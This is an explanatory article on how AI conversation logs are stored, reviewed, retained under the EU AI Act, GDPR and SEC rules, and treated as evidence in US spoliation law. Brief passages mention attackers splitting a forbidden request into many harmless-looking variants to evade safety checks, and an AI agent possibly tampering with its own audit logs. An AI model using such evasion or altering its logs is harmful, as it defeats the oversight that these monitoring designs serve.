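# Keeping records of AI conversations: accountability, privacy and candor

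## What an AI interaction log contains and why keeping it is disputed

An AI interaction log is the stored record of an exchange between a person and an AI system such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. It contains the prompts (what the person typed), the outputs (what the system generated) and any context, tool calls and metadata saved with them. People bring these assistants legal questions, business problems and private worries, so the logs can hold material that courts, regulators and safety researchers want and that users often want kept private. Lawyers, researchers and companies disagree about how much of it to keep.

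### A question about a defective product

In a hypothetical case, a quality manager at a company that imports dehumidifiers has three customer complaints about units that overheated. She opens the company's AI assistant, attaches a test report and asks whether the company has to tell the government. The assistant searches the company's shared files, fails to open a government web page, finds an old internal guideline and answers that the company has no duty to report until someone gets hurt. She does nothing further. A year later a unit sets fire to a house, and the family's lawyer wants to know what she asked and what the assistant answered.

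The answer was wrong. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires companies to report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information, even if no one has been injured. A company that is uncertain may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days, but the agency advises, "when in doubt, report." Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the duty may arise when a firm receives its first information about a potential hazard. The date on the manager's prompt is therefore important, because by that day the company had the complaints and someone there was already wondering about the law.

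Whether executives go to prison can depend on what they knew and when. In June 2025, a Los Angeles judge sentenced two dehumidifier importers, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, to 38 and 40 months in prison. According to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution*, trial evidence showed that they had received multiple reports by September 2012 that their units could catch fire, but kept selling them for at least six months without disclosing the hazard. Those events predate ChatGPT, but a dated prompt asking whether a fire hazard needs reporting would be useful evidence in a similar trial.

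### The parts of a full log

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an activity log as a record of all of a system's inputs and outputs, including those of the software around the model. Lawyers sometimes use the term more narrowly. K&L Gates' *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026) uses "activity logs" to mean data about when and how someone used a tool, and lists prompts and outputs separately. A company could therefore truthfully report that it keeps activity logs without having the text of any conversation.

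For the dehumidifier question, a full log in the wider sense would contain the following.

| Part of the log | In this case | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The manager's question and any follow-ups | What she knew, what she left out, what worried her |
| Output | The answer that no duty existed before an injury | What advice she had in front of her |
| System prompt | Standing instructions from the developer or employer, such as "follow company policy" | Whether those instructions steered the answer |
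| Attached files | The test report | What evidence of the defect the company held that day |
| Retrieved documents | The old internal guideline | Whether the error came from the company's own files |
| Tool calls | The file search and the failed attempt to open a web page | What the assistant looked up or changed, and what went wrong |
| Reasoning text | Intermediate text that the model generated before answering | Whether that text mentioned the 24-hour rule and the answer omitted it |
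| Model version and settings | Which model answered, and how the company had configured it | Whether the error recurs on a rerun, and who else may have received it |
| Time | The date and hour of each message | When the company had the information and how long it waited |
| User identifier | The manager's account | Whose account sent the question |

An investigator who had only the prompt and the output would see a wrong answer but could not tell whether the model invented the rule or copied it from the guideline. That difference determines whether the provider's model or the employer's filing system needs fixing, and it may also determine whom the family sues.

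Some records have the opposite gap and omit the text of the messages. The audit record that Microsoft describes for Copilot lists the files the assistant opened and marks each message as a prompt or a response. Microsoft's guidance on audit searches lists other fields for the plugins and the model's name, version and provider. The text is stored elsewhere, so an investigator with only the audit record could learn that Copilot opened the guideline at 10:14 on a Tuesday, but not what the manager had asked.

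Even a full log has limits as evidence. Ezell and colleagues caution that reasoning text is not always faithful to the process that produced the answer, so a chain of reasoning about the guideline would only be a lead to follow up. An account name does not prove who used the account. The log also would not show whether the manager believed the answer, or whether she would have reported the defect without it. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI*, point out that an organization may also have to reconstruct who reviewed an output and what action followed. Here, those facts would be in emails and meeting notes, if they were recorded at all.

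A log is also poor evidence of what an AI assistant did if the assistant could have rewritten it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a center within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has identified the integrity of audit trails as a gap and called for logs that AI agents cannot tamper with.

### Who holds a copy

The manager sees one conversation, but several records of it may exist. Her laptop may hold a browser history or an exported PDF, her employer may keep a compliance copy, the AI provider may have its own log, and any connected service, such as a search engine, may have recorded the query it received. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) lists personal devices, browser histories, exported PDFs and vendor-side logs among the places that companies tend to miss when they map their stored data.

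Deleting one of these copies may not delete the others. Microsoft, for example, stores copies of Copilot messages in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, which the user cannot easily open but compliance staff can search. In Microsoft's example, an employer retains messages for 30 days and a user deletes a prompt after 10 days. The message moves to a second hidden folder, where searches can still find it until shortly after the 30 days end. Microsoft warns that the messages visible in the app are "not an accurate reflection" of what the system has retained.

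Copilot also saves "memories", personalized information that it carries from one conversation to later ones. davidrobbins (2026) explains in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*, a post on a Microsoft security blog, that deleting a conversation does not delete memories derived from it. An order to preserve the mailbox does not cover memories, so a user can still delete them during a lawsuit. The order also does not automatically cover Copilot Pages, the editable documents that users make from answers, because Microsoft stores those in a different system.

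### Storing, reading, freezing and disclosing

Disputes about logs often run together four acts that different people perform for different reasons.

*Storing* a log means saving a copy until it is routinely deleted, after a retention period that varies by product and contract. A log can be stored without anyone reading it. *Reading* logs routinely means that an employer's compliance staff or a provider's reviewers go through conversations with no particular lawsuit in mind. OpenAI has such reviewers, and Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* cites the company's statement that they report a user to the police when a chat indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

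*Freezing* a log, which lawyers call a legal hold, means suspending its routine deletion because it may be evidence in a present or expected case. It does not give outsiders access to the text. A company's duty to freeze logs begins when it can reasonably anticipate litigation, and The National Law Review (2025) describes courts as increasingly clear that this duty covers prompts and outputs. Ramsden and Loring recount that in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including logs that users had asked it to delete.

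*Disclosing* a log means giving it to someone else. In a US lawsuit this mostly happens in discovery, when each side can demand relevant material from the other and from third parties. The family's lawyer would use discovery to get the manager's conversation, and the company might give it to that lawyer without the public seeing it.

A mass shooting in Canada shows how separate these acts can be. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025, eight months before the killings, without alerting the police, and that the shooter then set up another. Survivors, families and the provincial government are suing. On December 3, 2026, over OpenAI's objections, a federal judge in California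 ordered the release of the chat logs, apart from narrow redactions and the conversations about weapons and explosives. A rule about when to tell the police might have changed what happened, but a rule requiring longer storage would not have.

### What retention is for and what it costs

People who want logs kept have three purposes. The first is oversight, which means checking whether the system and its users are following the rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers of autonomous agents to record inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, so that authorized parties can reconstruct its decisions. The second is litigation, as with the family's claim. The third is incident analysis, which tries to find out why a harm happened so that it does not happen again. Ezell and colleagues note that public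 databases of AI incidents draw on news stories and voluntary reports, and so lack the logs needed to work out a cause.

These purposes call for different parts of the log. The family's lawyer wants the manager's words and the date. An incident investigator hardly needs to know who she was, but does need the guideline, the failed web request and the model version. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue on similar grounds that developers, auditors, users and affected outsiders each need their own view of a record. They add that a log only provides evidence for accountability, and somebody must still have the power to question the people responsible and require a remedy. Of the 63 papers and documents on AI agents they examined, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces and one clearly showed a way to contest an action. This suggests that designers describe recording far more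 readily than ways to contest an agent's actions. We can't infer from it what companies have in place internally, because the study chose documents rich in technical detail and looked only at what was public.

Loss of privacy is the more obvious of the two main drawbacks of keeping logs. The manager's log contains her own words as well as the names and complaints of three customers who never used the assistant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log may combine the full task, intermediate reasoning, retrieved personal data and details of access credentials, which makes it a high-value target for attackers. Consumer logs can be even more intimate. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that people turn to chatbots with health concerns and legal worries, and for emotional support.

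Keeping logs can also discourage candor, the willingness to write down doubts, mistakes and unfinished thoughts. Lawyers and social scientists call it a chilling effect when people forgo lawful speech, questions or actions because they fear that someone will record or judge them. In the dehumidifier case, a manager who pictures a hostile lawyer reading her prompt may decide not to ask whether the defect needs reporting, and her company then loses a chance to learn that it does.

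### How a prompt differs from an email

Cox and Dabdoub, both litigators, treat prompts much like the embarrassing emails companies have dealt with for decades. They describe a manager who, during a product scare, pastes internal emails into a consumer chatbot and asks for the likely allegations and some rehearsed deposition answers. They advise assuming that anything typed outside a controlled legal channel is an ordinary business record that the other side can demand.

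That seems right as a description of what a court may do with a prompt, but it leaves out how the contents of prompts differ from those of emails. People often write prompts before they have settled on what to say, whereas they usually send emails afterward. The manager might type "what happens if we don't report this?", then ask for the arguments on the other side, then have the assistant draft a memo urging the company to report. Someone who read only the first prompt could take it for the start of a cover-up, though the whole sequence shows her working her way to the right answer.

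Private users do the same. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a teenage boy who asked ChatGPT what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His question ended up in court filings. People send half-formed emails too, so AI logs differ from email in degree, but the difference helps explain why Ramsden and Loring say that AI transcripts can preserve "unusually organized evidence of strategy and intent". The same quality makes the transcripts damaging to the person who typed them.

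### The case for keeping logs and the case against

The best argument for retention is that nobody knows at the time which conversation will matter. If the company deletes its logs after a few weeks, a year later only the manager's memory is left, and by then both she and her employer have reasons to remember selectively. The log might well help her by showing that she asked promptly, supplied the test report and received a wrong answer drawn from her employer's own files. It would also let the company find the guideline before another manager relied on it. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers store complete logs by default for an initial period, and for longer where an incident is more likely or could be more severe.

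However, most conversations will never be evidence, and keeping all of them exposes every user for the sake of a few cases. Ramsden and Loring, who advise companies on keeping these records, hold that broad retention creates privacy, security and discovery risks, and that having no record "may be the correct result" where a company has chosen that deliberately and can explain the choice. The objection from candor also disputes the benefit of retention, because people who know that their prompts will be kept may never write the frank ones. The archive would then hold mostly careful questions from people with little to hide, and the manager with the three complaints would have asked a colleague in person or not asked at all.

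## How long conversations are kept and which laws set the limits

No general law specifies how long OpenAI, Anthropic or Google must keep an ordinary conversation, so each company sets its own retention periods. These vary with the product, the user's settings and whether a safety system has flagged the text. A company can be subject both to laws that require particular businesses to keep records for a minimum time and to European privacy law, which requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

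### What the providers do with a consumer chat

The periods below for ChatGPT and Claude come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. A notice from Google (2025) describes what happens to deleted Gemini chats. Gemini's 18-month default comes from *Three-Year Conversation Retention Period* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms.

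| What the user does | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the chat in the history | OpenAI keeps it until the user deletes it | Anthropic sets no fixed period, and the user can delete it at any time | Google keeps it for 18 months by default |
| Deletes the chat | It leaves the history at once and OpenAI's systems within 30 days | It leaves the history at once and Anthropic's storage within 30 days | It leaves the account, but Google keeps any copy that human reviewers have seen for up to three years |
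| Uses a temporary or "incognito" chat | OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety | Anthropic does not train on it, whatever the user's settings | Google keeps it for 72 hours |
| Lets the company train on chats | OpenAI may keep a de-identified copy even after deletion, with no stated limit | Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years | Google may show chats to reviewers, whose copies last up to three years |

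A user who deletes a chat in ChatGPT or Claude can expect the company's copy to disappear within about a month, with some exceptions. OpenAI may keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, as it did in 2025, when a court order overrode its deletion policy. It also exempts chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Files that the user saved separately stay in ChatGPT's library until the user deletes them too.

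Anthropic publishes the retention periods for its exceptions. If its automated systems flag a chat as violating the usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven years. If a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years. Someone who gives a thumbs-down to a bad answer about a medical problem probably doesn't know this. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but cannot remove it from a model Anthropic has already trained on it.

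The choice of chat mode can determine whether evidence survives. Suppose the quality manager with the overheating dehumidifiers had asked her question from a personal account. If she left the chat in her ChatGPT history, it would still be there when the house burned down a year later. If she used a temporary chat, OpenAI would normally delete its copy within 30 days, and Gemini would keep the chat for three days. People choose between these modes for privacy or tidiness, and hardly anyone considers a future lawsuit.

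Employers have more say over their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organizations can set how long OpenAI keeps their data. Google Workspace administrators can do the same for Gemini chats. When developers build products on OpenAI's models through its API, the connection that lets one program call another, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse. These logs may contain prompts and responses.

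Anthropic keeps business customers' records much longer for some products than for others. *API and data retention* lists 30 days as the standard setting for a developer's workspace, and employers can choose the period for ordinary chats in Claude's business plans. But the company also gives employers' compliance staff access to transcripts of sessions that employees run on their own machines, in tools such as Claude Code. Those transcripts are kept for six years unless the employer has set a shorter period. Some cloud sessions have no default period. An employer that has thought carefully about its chat settings may therefore have a large archive of coding sessions it never decided to keep.

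### A comparison of five chatbots

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, collected privacy policies, help pages and screenshots of settings between February 1 and 23, 2026. The study covers adults typing in ordinary consumer accounts and leaves out business contracts and voice. Its findings concern what the companies tell users and what they reserve the right to do, because it does not test what the companies do inside their systems.

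All five companies train on consumer chats by default. Users can opt out, but Christakis found that this choice was often bundled with other choices. Turning off Gemini's activity setting generally stops Google from saving chats, so users who object to training also can't resume old conversations. At two or more of the other companies, a single click on thumbs up or thumbs down overrides the user's opt-out for that whole conversation. At Anthropic, agreeing to training extends storage from 30 days to five years, unless the user deletes the chat.

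All five also reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Gemini warned users about this on the screen where they type. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads for US adults on its two cheapest plans. If a user has the memory feature on, the system uses past conversations to choose the ads.

Christakis calls these findings "structural opacity" rather than abuse, which seems fair. The companies publish most of the relevant facts, but scatter them across policies and help pages that few people open before typing something private. The study cites a Consumer Reports survey in which 45% of US adults thought chatbot companies should never store health information, and a British study in which 76% of users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. Christakis concedes that there is little evidence on what users expect. Nobody has yet asked a large representative sample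 what they think happens to a chat after they send it.

Christakis's shorter article, *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, argues that warnings cannot close this gap, because the product still encourages people to confide what they are warned not to share. The study therefore recommends that companies let users keep their chat history without having it used for training. Its main proposal is a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with strict retention limits, no training and no routine human access.

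### People who read the chats

In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) described how OpenAI was using its right to read ChatGPT conversations. Drawing on leaked documents and real prompts, Cox reported that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies. Part of the aim was to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. That is a serious safety purpose, since several lawsuits blame an earlier model's sycophancy for users' suicides. But one person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analyzing what they had written.

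The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they read the conversations, but the company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that reviewers can see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes indicates what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI also says its filter can miss uncommon identifiers. The logs are therefore only weakly de-identified. A reviewer who reads about a rare illness, a small town and a dispute with a named employer may be able to identify the user without a username.

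Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Constantin says this applies to users who switch the setting on, whereas Christakis counts Anthropic among the companies that train by default. The two descriptions are compatible because when Anthropic introduced the choice in 2025, it showed existing users a pop-up with the switch already on. A person who clicked "accept" without reading had, in the company's terms, allowed it.

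Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. No court has ruled on those claims. The case may depend largely on what OpenAI told users and where. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users about the reviews, the company did not answer, but it pointed to a help page after the story was published.

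A similar question about notice arises in European law. An EU banking agency had passed people's comments, without their names, to a consulting firm. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the agency's duty to inform those people arose when it collected their comments, regardless of whether the consultants could identify anyone. Constantin applies this to OpenAI and concludes that the company owed users notice when it collected the conversation, even if a contractor could not identify them later. The ruling interpreted the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the parallel rules for companies have nearly the same wording. The argument is therefore a good one, though it does not settle whether a help page is enough notice.

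### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Some businesses want the provider to keep nothing. Under a contract term called zero data retention, a provider does not store business customers' prompts and outputs after answering, except in stated cases. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that its staff cannot review their content. It names an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

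Anthropic's zero-retention contracts have a longer list of exceptions. They do not cover its consumer plans, the ordinary chat screens in its business plans, or features that need storage to work. When a customer submits a large batch of requests for later processing, Anthropic keeps the data for 29 days. It keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. Anthropic's software does not block customers with these contracts from using such features, so a programmer who adds one to a product can take some of the customer's data outside the contract without seeing an error message. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a session, the company may keep the text for up to two years regardless of the contract.

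In June 2026, Anthropic went further and required 30 days of retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, each harmless or trivial-looking alone, in the hope that one gets through. The company says its staff cannot read the retained text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open it when, for example, the safety systems flag something. A tamper-proof log records each access.

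Many customers objected to the data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that it led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their own use of the models. In August, OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to look for patterns across requests while the customer held the text or the encryption keys. OpenAI would receive only the category and severity of an alert. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system that, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts to the customer's staff.

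Willing's headline overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models as recent as November 9, 2026, still gives 30 days as the default retention period. While Anthropic phases in the new system, eligible customers may temporarily use the general-release models with zero retention for their own internal applications.

The dispute matters for accountability because both new systems rely on someone keeping the conversations for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic agree that checking each request separately and then discarding it misses some serious misuse, but they have conceded that customers can hold the logs themselves. A bank that keeps 30 days of logs in its own cloud has zero data retention with Anthropic, but a regulator or an opposing lawyer can still ask the bank for those logs.

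### Laws that set a minimum

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest logging duty, but it covers only "high-risk" systems. These include AI used to judge job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide on public benefits, as well as safety components in certain products. The Act does not require anyone to keep a chat in which a person asks ChatGPT for help with a cover letter, because that person is not using a high-risk system.

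Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep those logs for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organization that uses the system in its work. Each has to keep only the logs under its control. If a hospital's vendor operates under zero retention, the vendor may have no logs to keep, and in practice the duty will fall on the hospital.

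Six months is the minimum under both provisions, which require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. That period could be longer where harm takes years to appear. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can override both provisions.

Article 12 of the Act requires these logs to record events relevant to three purposes: spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The Act does not explicitly require the full text of a conversation. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

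A company could therefore argue that recording times, model versions, results and error codes is enough. For many systems it would be, but the argument is weaker for a conversational assistant, because no one can tell from a record without the text, such as Copilot's audit record, that an answer was wrong or discriminatory. The Act is best read as requiring whatever content someone would need to notice the risks of that particular system, which may include some text but rarely every word. Companies will have to decide what to keep until regulators or technical standards give more detail.

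An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products, such as machinery, that EU safety laws already regulate.

US securities law has older and stricter rules for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep business communications for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. The rule covers letters and emails to customers as well as memos between colleagues. Firms must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or in a system that can recreate the original after a change.

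FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reminded firms in a 2024 notice that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Its 2026 oversight report suggests that firms consider monitoring prompts and outputs, storing logs of both for accountability and troubleshooting, and tracking which model version they used and when. The report says it creates no new legal requirements, and neither document says that firms must keep every prompt.

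The rule applies differently depending on how the firm used the AI. If a brokerage's chatbot answers a customer's question about a fund, the firm has communicated with the customer and should keep the exchange. If a broker has an assistant draft an email and then sends it, the email is plainly a record. When someone sends colleagues an AI meeting summary that concerns the firm's business, the summary becomes a record too.

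The rule is harder to apply when a broker privately asks an assistant to explain a bond. It covers communications sent and received, and it is doubtful whether typing a question into software counts. A cautious firm may keep the prompt anyway, because the SEC has imposed heavy fines over business messages on personal phones. Brokers' rough questions can therefore stay on file for years because of a rule written for correspondence. Public records laws set separate minimum periods for government bodies.

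### Laws that set a maximum

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, limits how long personal data can be kept. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, so the law applies to most conversations with an AI assistant. It protects the people a prompt mentions as well as the person who wrote it. The three customers who complained about their dehumidifiers would have rights over the manager's log if they lived in the EU.

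Three rules in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limit retention. Under data minimization, a company may collect and hold only the data it needs for a stated purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep data in identifiable form for "no longer than is necessary" for that purpose. The right to erasure lets people demand deletion, for example when the company no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on.

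None of these rules gives a number of days. The company has to choose a period, tell people what it is or how it will decide, and be able to defend it. Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. France's data protection authority recommends keeping logs of who accessed or changed personal data for six months to a year in most cases, a range that starts at the AI Act's minimum.

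In 2022 the Court of Justice applied the storage rule to a test database in a Hungarian case. The internet provider Digi had copied customer data into the database to fix a fault, then left the copy in place until an ethical hacker got into it more than a year later. The court held that a company may not keep such a copy for longer than it needs to run the tests and correct the errors. An AI company that saves conversations "for debugging" would face the same objection if it kept them after fixing the bug.

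Even after names are removed, the GDPR continues to apply if the company or someone working with it could still reasonably identify the writer from the text. This matters for the de-identified copies that OpenAI and Anthropic may keep for training. Keeping them for a long time is easiest to defend if the text can't be traced to anyone, and the contractors' experience with ChatGPT prompts suggests that filters don't always achieve that.

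The GDPR also lets a company refuse to erase data to the extent that it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The obligation must come from the law of the EU or a member state, so an order from an American court does not qualify on that ground alone, although the exception for legal claims may still apply. Neither exception covers keeping old chats just because they might be useful someday, since that reasoning would justify keeping everything forever, which the storage rule forbids.

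Under the GDPR, a company may store personal data for 30 days if it has a lawful reason and protects the data properly. People sometimes overstate the regulation as a ban on all retention. Willing, for instance, writes that banks and hospitals could not adopt Anthropic's models because storing proprietary data violates GDPR requirements, but trade secrets are not personal data, which is what the GDPR governs. Banks have good grounds to object to a provider holding their customers' data, but many of those grounds come from their contracts, confidentiality duties and regulators' rules.

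### One loan refusal, two duties

Suppose that on March 1, 2028, a woman applies to a German bank for a car loan. A loan officer gives an AI assistant her pay slips, her bank statements and her email explaining that she missed two payments during an illness. The assistant rates her a poor risk. The officer asks two follow-up questions, agrees with the rating and refuses the loan. The log contains all of this.

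Assessing an individual's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, and the duties will apply by March 2028. If the bank bought the system for that purpose, it is a deployer and must keep the automatic logs under its control until at least September 1. If the bank itself put a general-purpose assistant to that use, the AI Act treats it as the provider, and it must also make sure that the system can produce suitable logs. As a financial institution, the bank must keep the logs with the documentation that EU financial law requires.

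The bank has reasons to keep the log for longer. EU consumer credit rules entitle a borrower to an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess her, and the bank would struggle to explain a decision it could not reconstruct. She might also sue, and under Germany's ordinary limitation period, a claim that arose in 2028, and that she knew about, would expire at the end of 2031. The log could provide evidence that the officer checked the rating properly, or that the illness had counted against her.

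But the bank cannot simply keep everything until 2031. Most refused applicants never sue, and this log contains detailed information about one woman's finances and health. The GDPR gives health data special protection. If she asks for erasure in May 2028, the bank can refuse as far as the AI Act's six-month minimum applies. If she asks again in October, the bank needs another reason, and it has to explain why it needs the whole conversation, not just part of it, for a possible lawsuit.

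Deleting the log also needs a justification. If the bank erases it in September and she alleges discrimination the following year, neither side can show what the assistant produced or what the officer asked. She may want the bank to keep the log, and the GDPR allows a person who needs data for a legal claim to require a company to keep it and stop using it for anything else.

The bank could justify keeping different parts of the conversation record for different lengths of time. No law sets the schedule below, and a regulator might disagree with any line of it.

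| Part of the log | Reason to keep it | Reason to delete it | A defensible period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, model version, rating and name of the officer | Shows which system the bank used and who checked the result | Little, since it contains few private details | Until the end of 2031 |
| Income, debts and stated reasons for refusal | Allows the bank to explain and defend the decision | Reveals her finances | Until the end of 2031, with access only for staff who handle complaints |
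| Full text of the exchange | Could show that the officer steered the assistant or ignored a warning | Contains much that had no bearing on the loan | Six months, or longer if she complains |
| Her account of the illness | Could show whether it influenced the rating | Health data that the bank probably did not need | Only as long as the full text, and the officer should have left it out if possible |

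The design of the system affects this schedule. If the assistant's automatic log includes the full text, the six-month minimum probably covers that text, even though Article 12 might have allowed a much less detailed log. A bank that logs more than it needs may therefore have to keep text it would rather delete, so it would do better to decide what to log before the first applicant uses the system.

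If the woman's lawyer sent the bank a letter in August 2028, the bank would have an actual dispute, which would justify keeping her whole conversation past September. It would still delete other applicants' conversations on schedule.

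## When deleting messages counts as destroying evidence

A US company may generally delete its messages on any schedule it likes, unless a law such as the SEC's rule for broker-dealers sets a minimum retention period. But once the company has reason to expect a lawsuit or an investigation, losing relevant messages can be spoliation, which means losing or destroying evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. Judges developed most of the rules in disputes about email and workplace chat, and are now applying them to employees' conversations with AI assistants.

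### What a court asks when messages are missing

The duty to preserve comes from earlier court decisions. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an influential 2003 ruling, a federal court in New York held that once a party reasonably anticipates litigation, it must suspend routine deletion and put a legal hold in place. The duty can begin before anyone files a lawsuit. Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a law firm's survey of the cases, explains that a subpoena, an investigation order or a company's own awareness of a potential claim can trigger it.

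In the dehumidifier case, a letter from the family's lawyer after the fire would clearly trigger the duty to preserve evidence. The three earlier complaints are harder to judge, because the units had not yet injured anyone and no customer had threatened to sue. The manager's prompt could decide the question, since a lawyer could cite it as proof that the company already expected legal trouble. The company might then have had to keep the prompt from roughly the day she typed it.

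A legal hold usually starts with a written notice to the people likely to have relevant material. The organization also has to make sure that recipients understand and follow the notice, and change any settings that would delete the material anyway, and its lawyers have to keep checking. Kilpatrick cites a federal decision from Illinois that found an instruction to "save everything" inadequate, because lawyers must explain where the data might be and warn people to turn off automatic deletion.

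If electronic material disappears despite the duty, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits what a federal judge may do about it. Under the text that e-Discovery Team reproduces, the judge has to work through several questions:

1. Should the party have preserved the material? If it disappeared before the duty arose, the rule does not apply.
2. Did it disappear because the party failed to take reasonable steps? The committee that drafted the rule acknowledged, in a note included in EDRM's *Rule 37*, that perfection is "often impossible". The routine, good-faith operation of a computer system counts in a party's favor.
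3. Can the party restore the material or replace it from another source, such as a colleague's copy?
4. Did the loss prejudice the other side, meaning that it damaged that side's ability to make its case? If so, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as extra discovery at the deleting party's expense.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the material? Only then may the judge presume that it was unfavorable, tell a jury that it may or must presume so (an adverse inference), dismiss the case or enter a default judgment.

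The last two questions separate carelessness from concealment. According to an article in the National Law Review, many courts imposed severe sanctions for negligence or gross negligence before 2015. The current rule ended that practice. If the dehumidifier company's IT department forgot to suspend a 30-day deletion setting after the fire, the family could ask for measures to repair the damage to its case. If the manager read about the fire and then deleted her prompt to keep it from the family's lawyer, the company could face an adverse inference.

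### Google's 24-hour chats

The best-known dispute about disappearing workplace messages began when Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google in 2020 over its app store. Judge James Donato in San Francisco handled the case alongside related suits by app developers, users and state attorneys general. Google's internal chat tool deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned on the history setting, and Google kept that default even for employees under a legal hold. It told those employees to turn history on when they discussed the subject of a case, but let each of them decide whether a conversation qualified.

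Judge Donato heard testimony on the practice in January 2023. *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, a collection of court papers compiled by Edelman, a longtime critic of the company, quotes Donato as saying that Google had left the decision to save chats "to the discretion of each individual" under a legal hold and had not checked what those people did. Donato also said there was "little doubt" that the chats could have contained relevant evidence.

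Google answered that it had taken reasonable steps and that the rule "does not call for perfection". It also argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no prejudice, since they already had a huge collection of its contracts, emails and strategy documents and could not explain what chats would add. Donato rejected this defense in March 2023. *Antitrust Sanctions* (Herrold and Jacobs, 2024) reports that he found a voluntary system run by employees insufficient under Rule 37(e) and ordered Google to pay attorneys' fees. At trial he also told the jury that it could consider the missing chats. In a later order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) described the failure to preserve them as willful. The jury had found for Epic by then, though nobody outside the jury room can know how much the missing chats affected the verdict.

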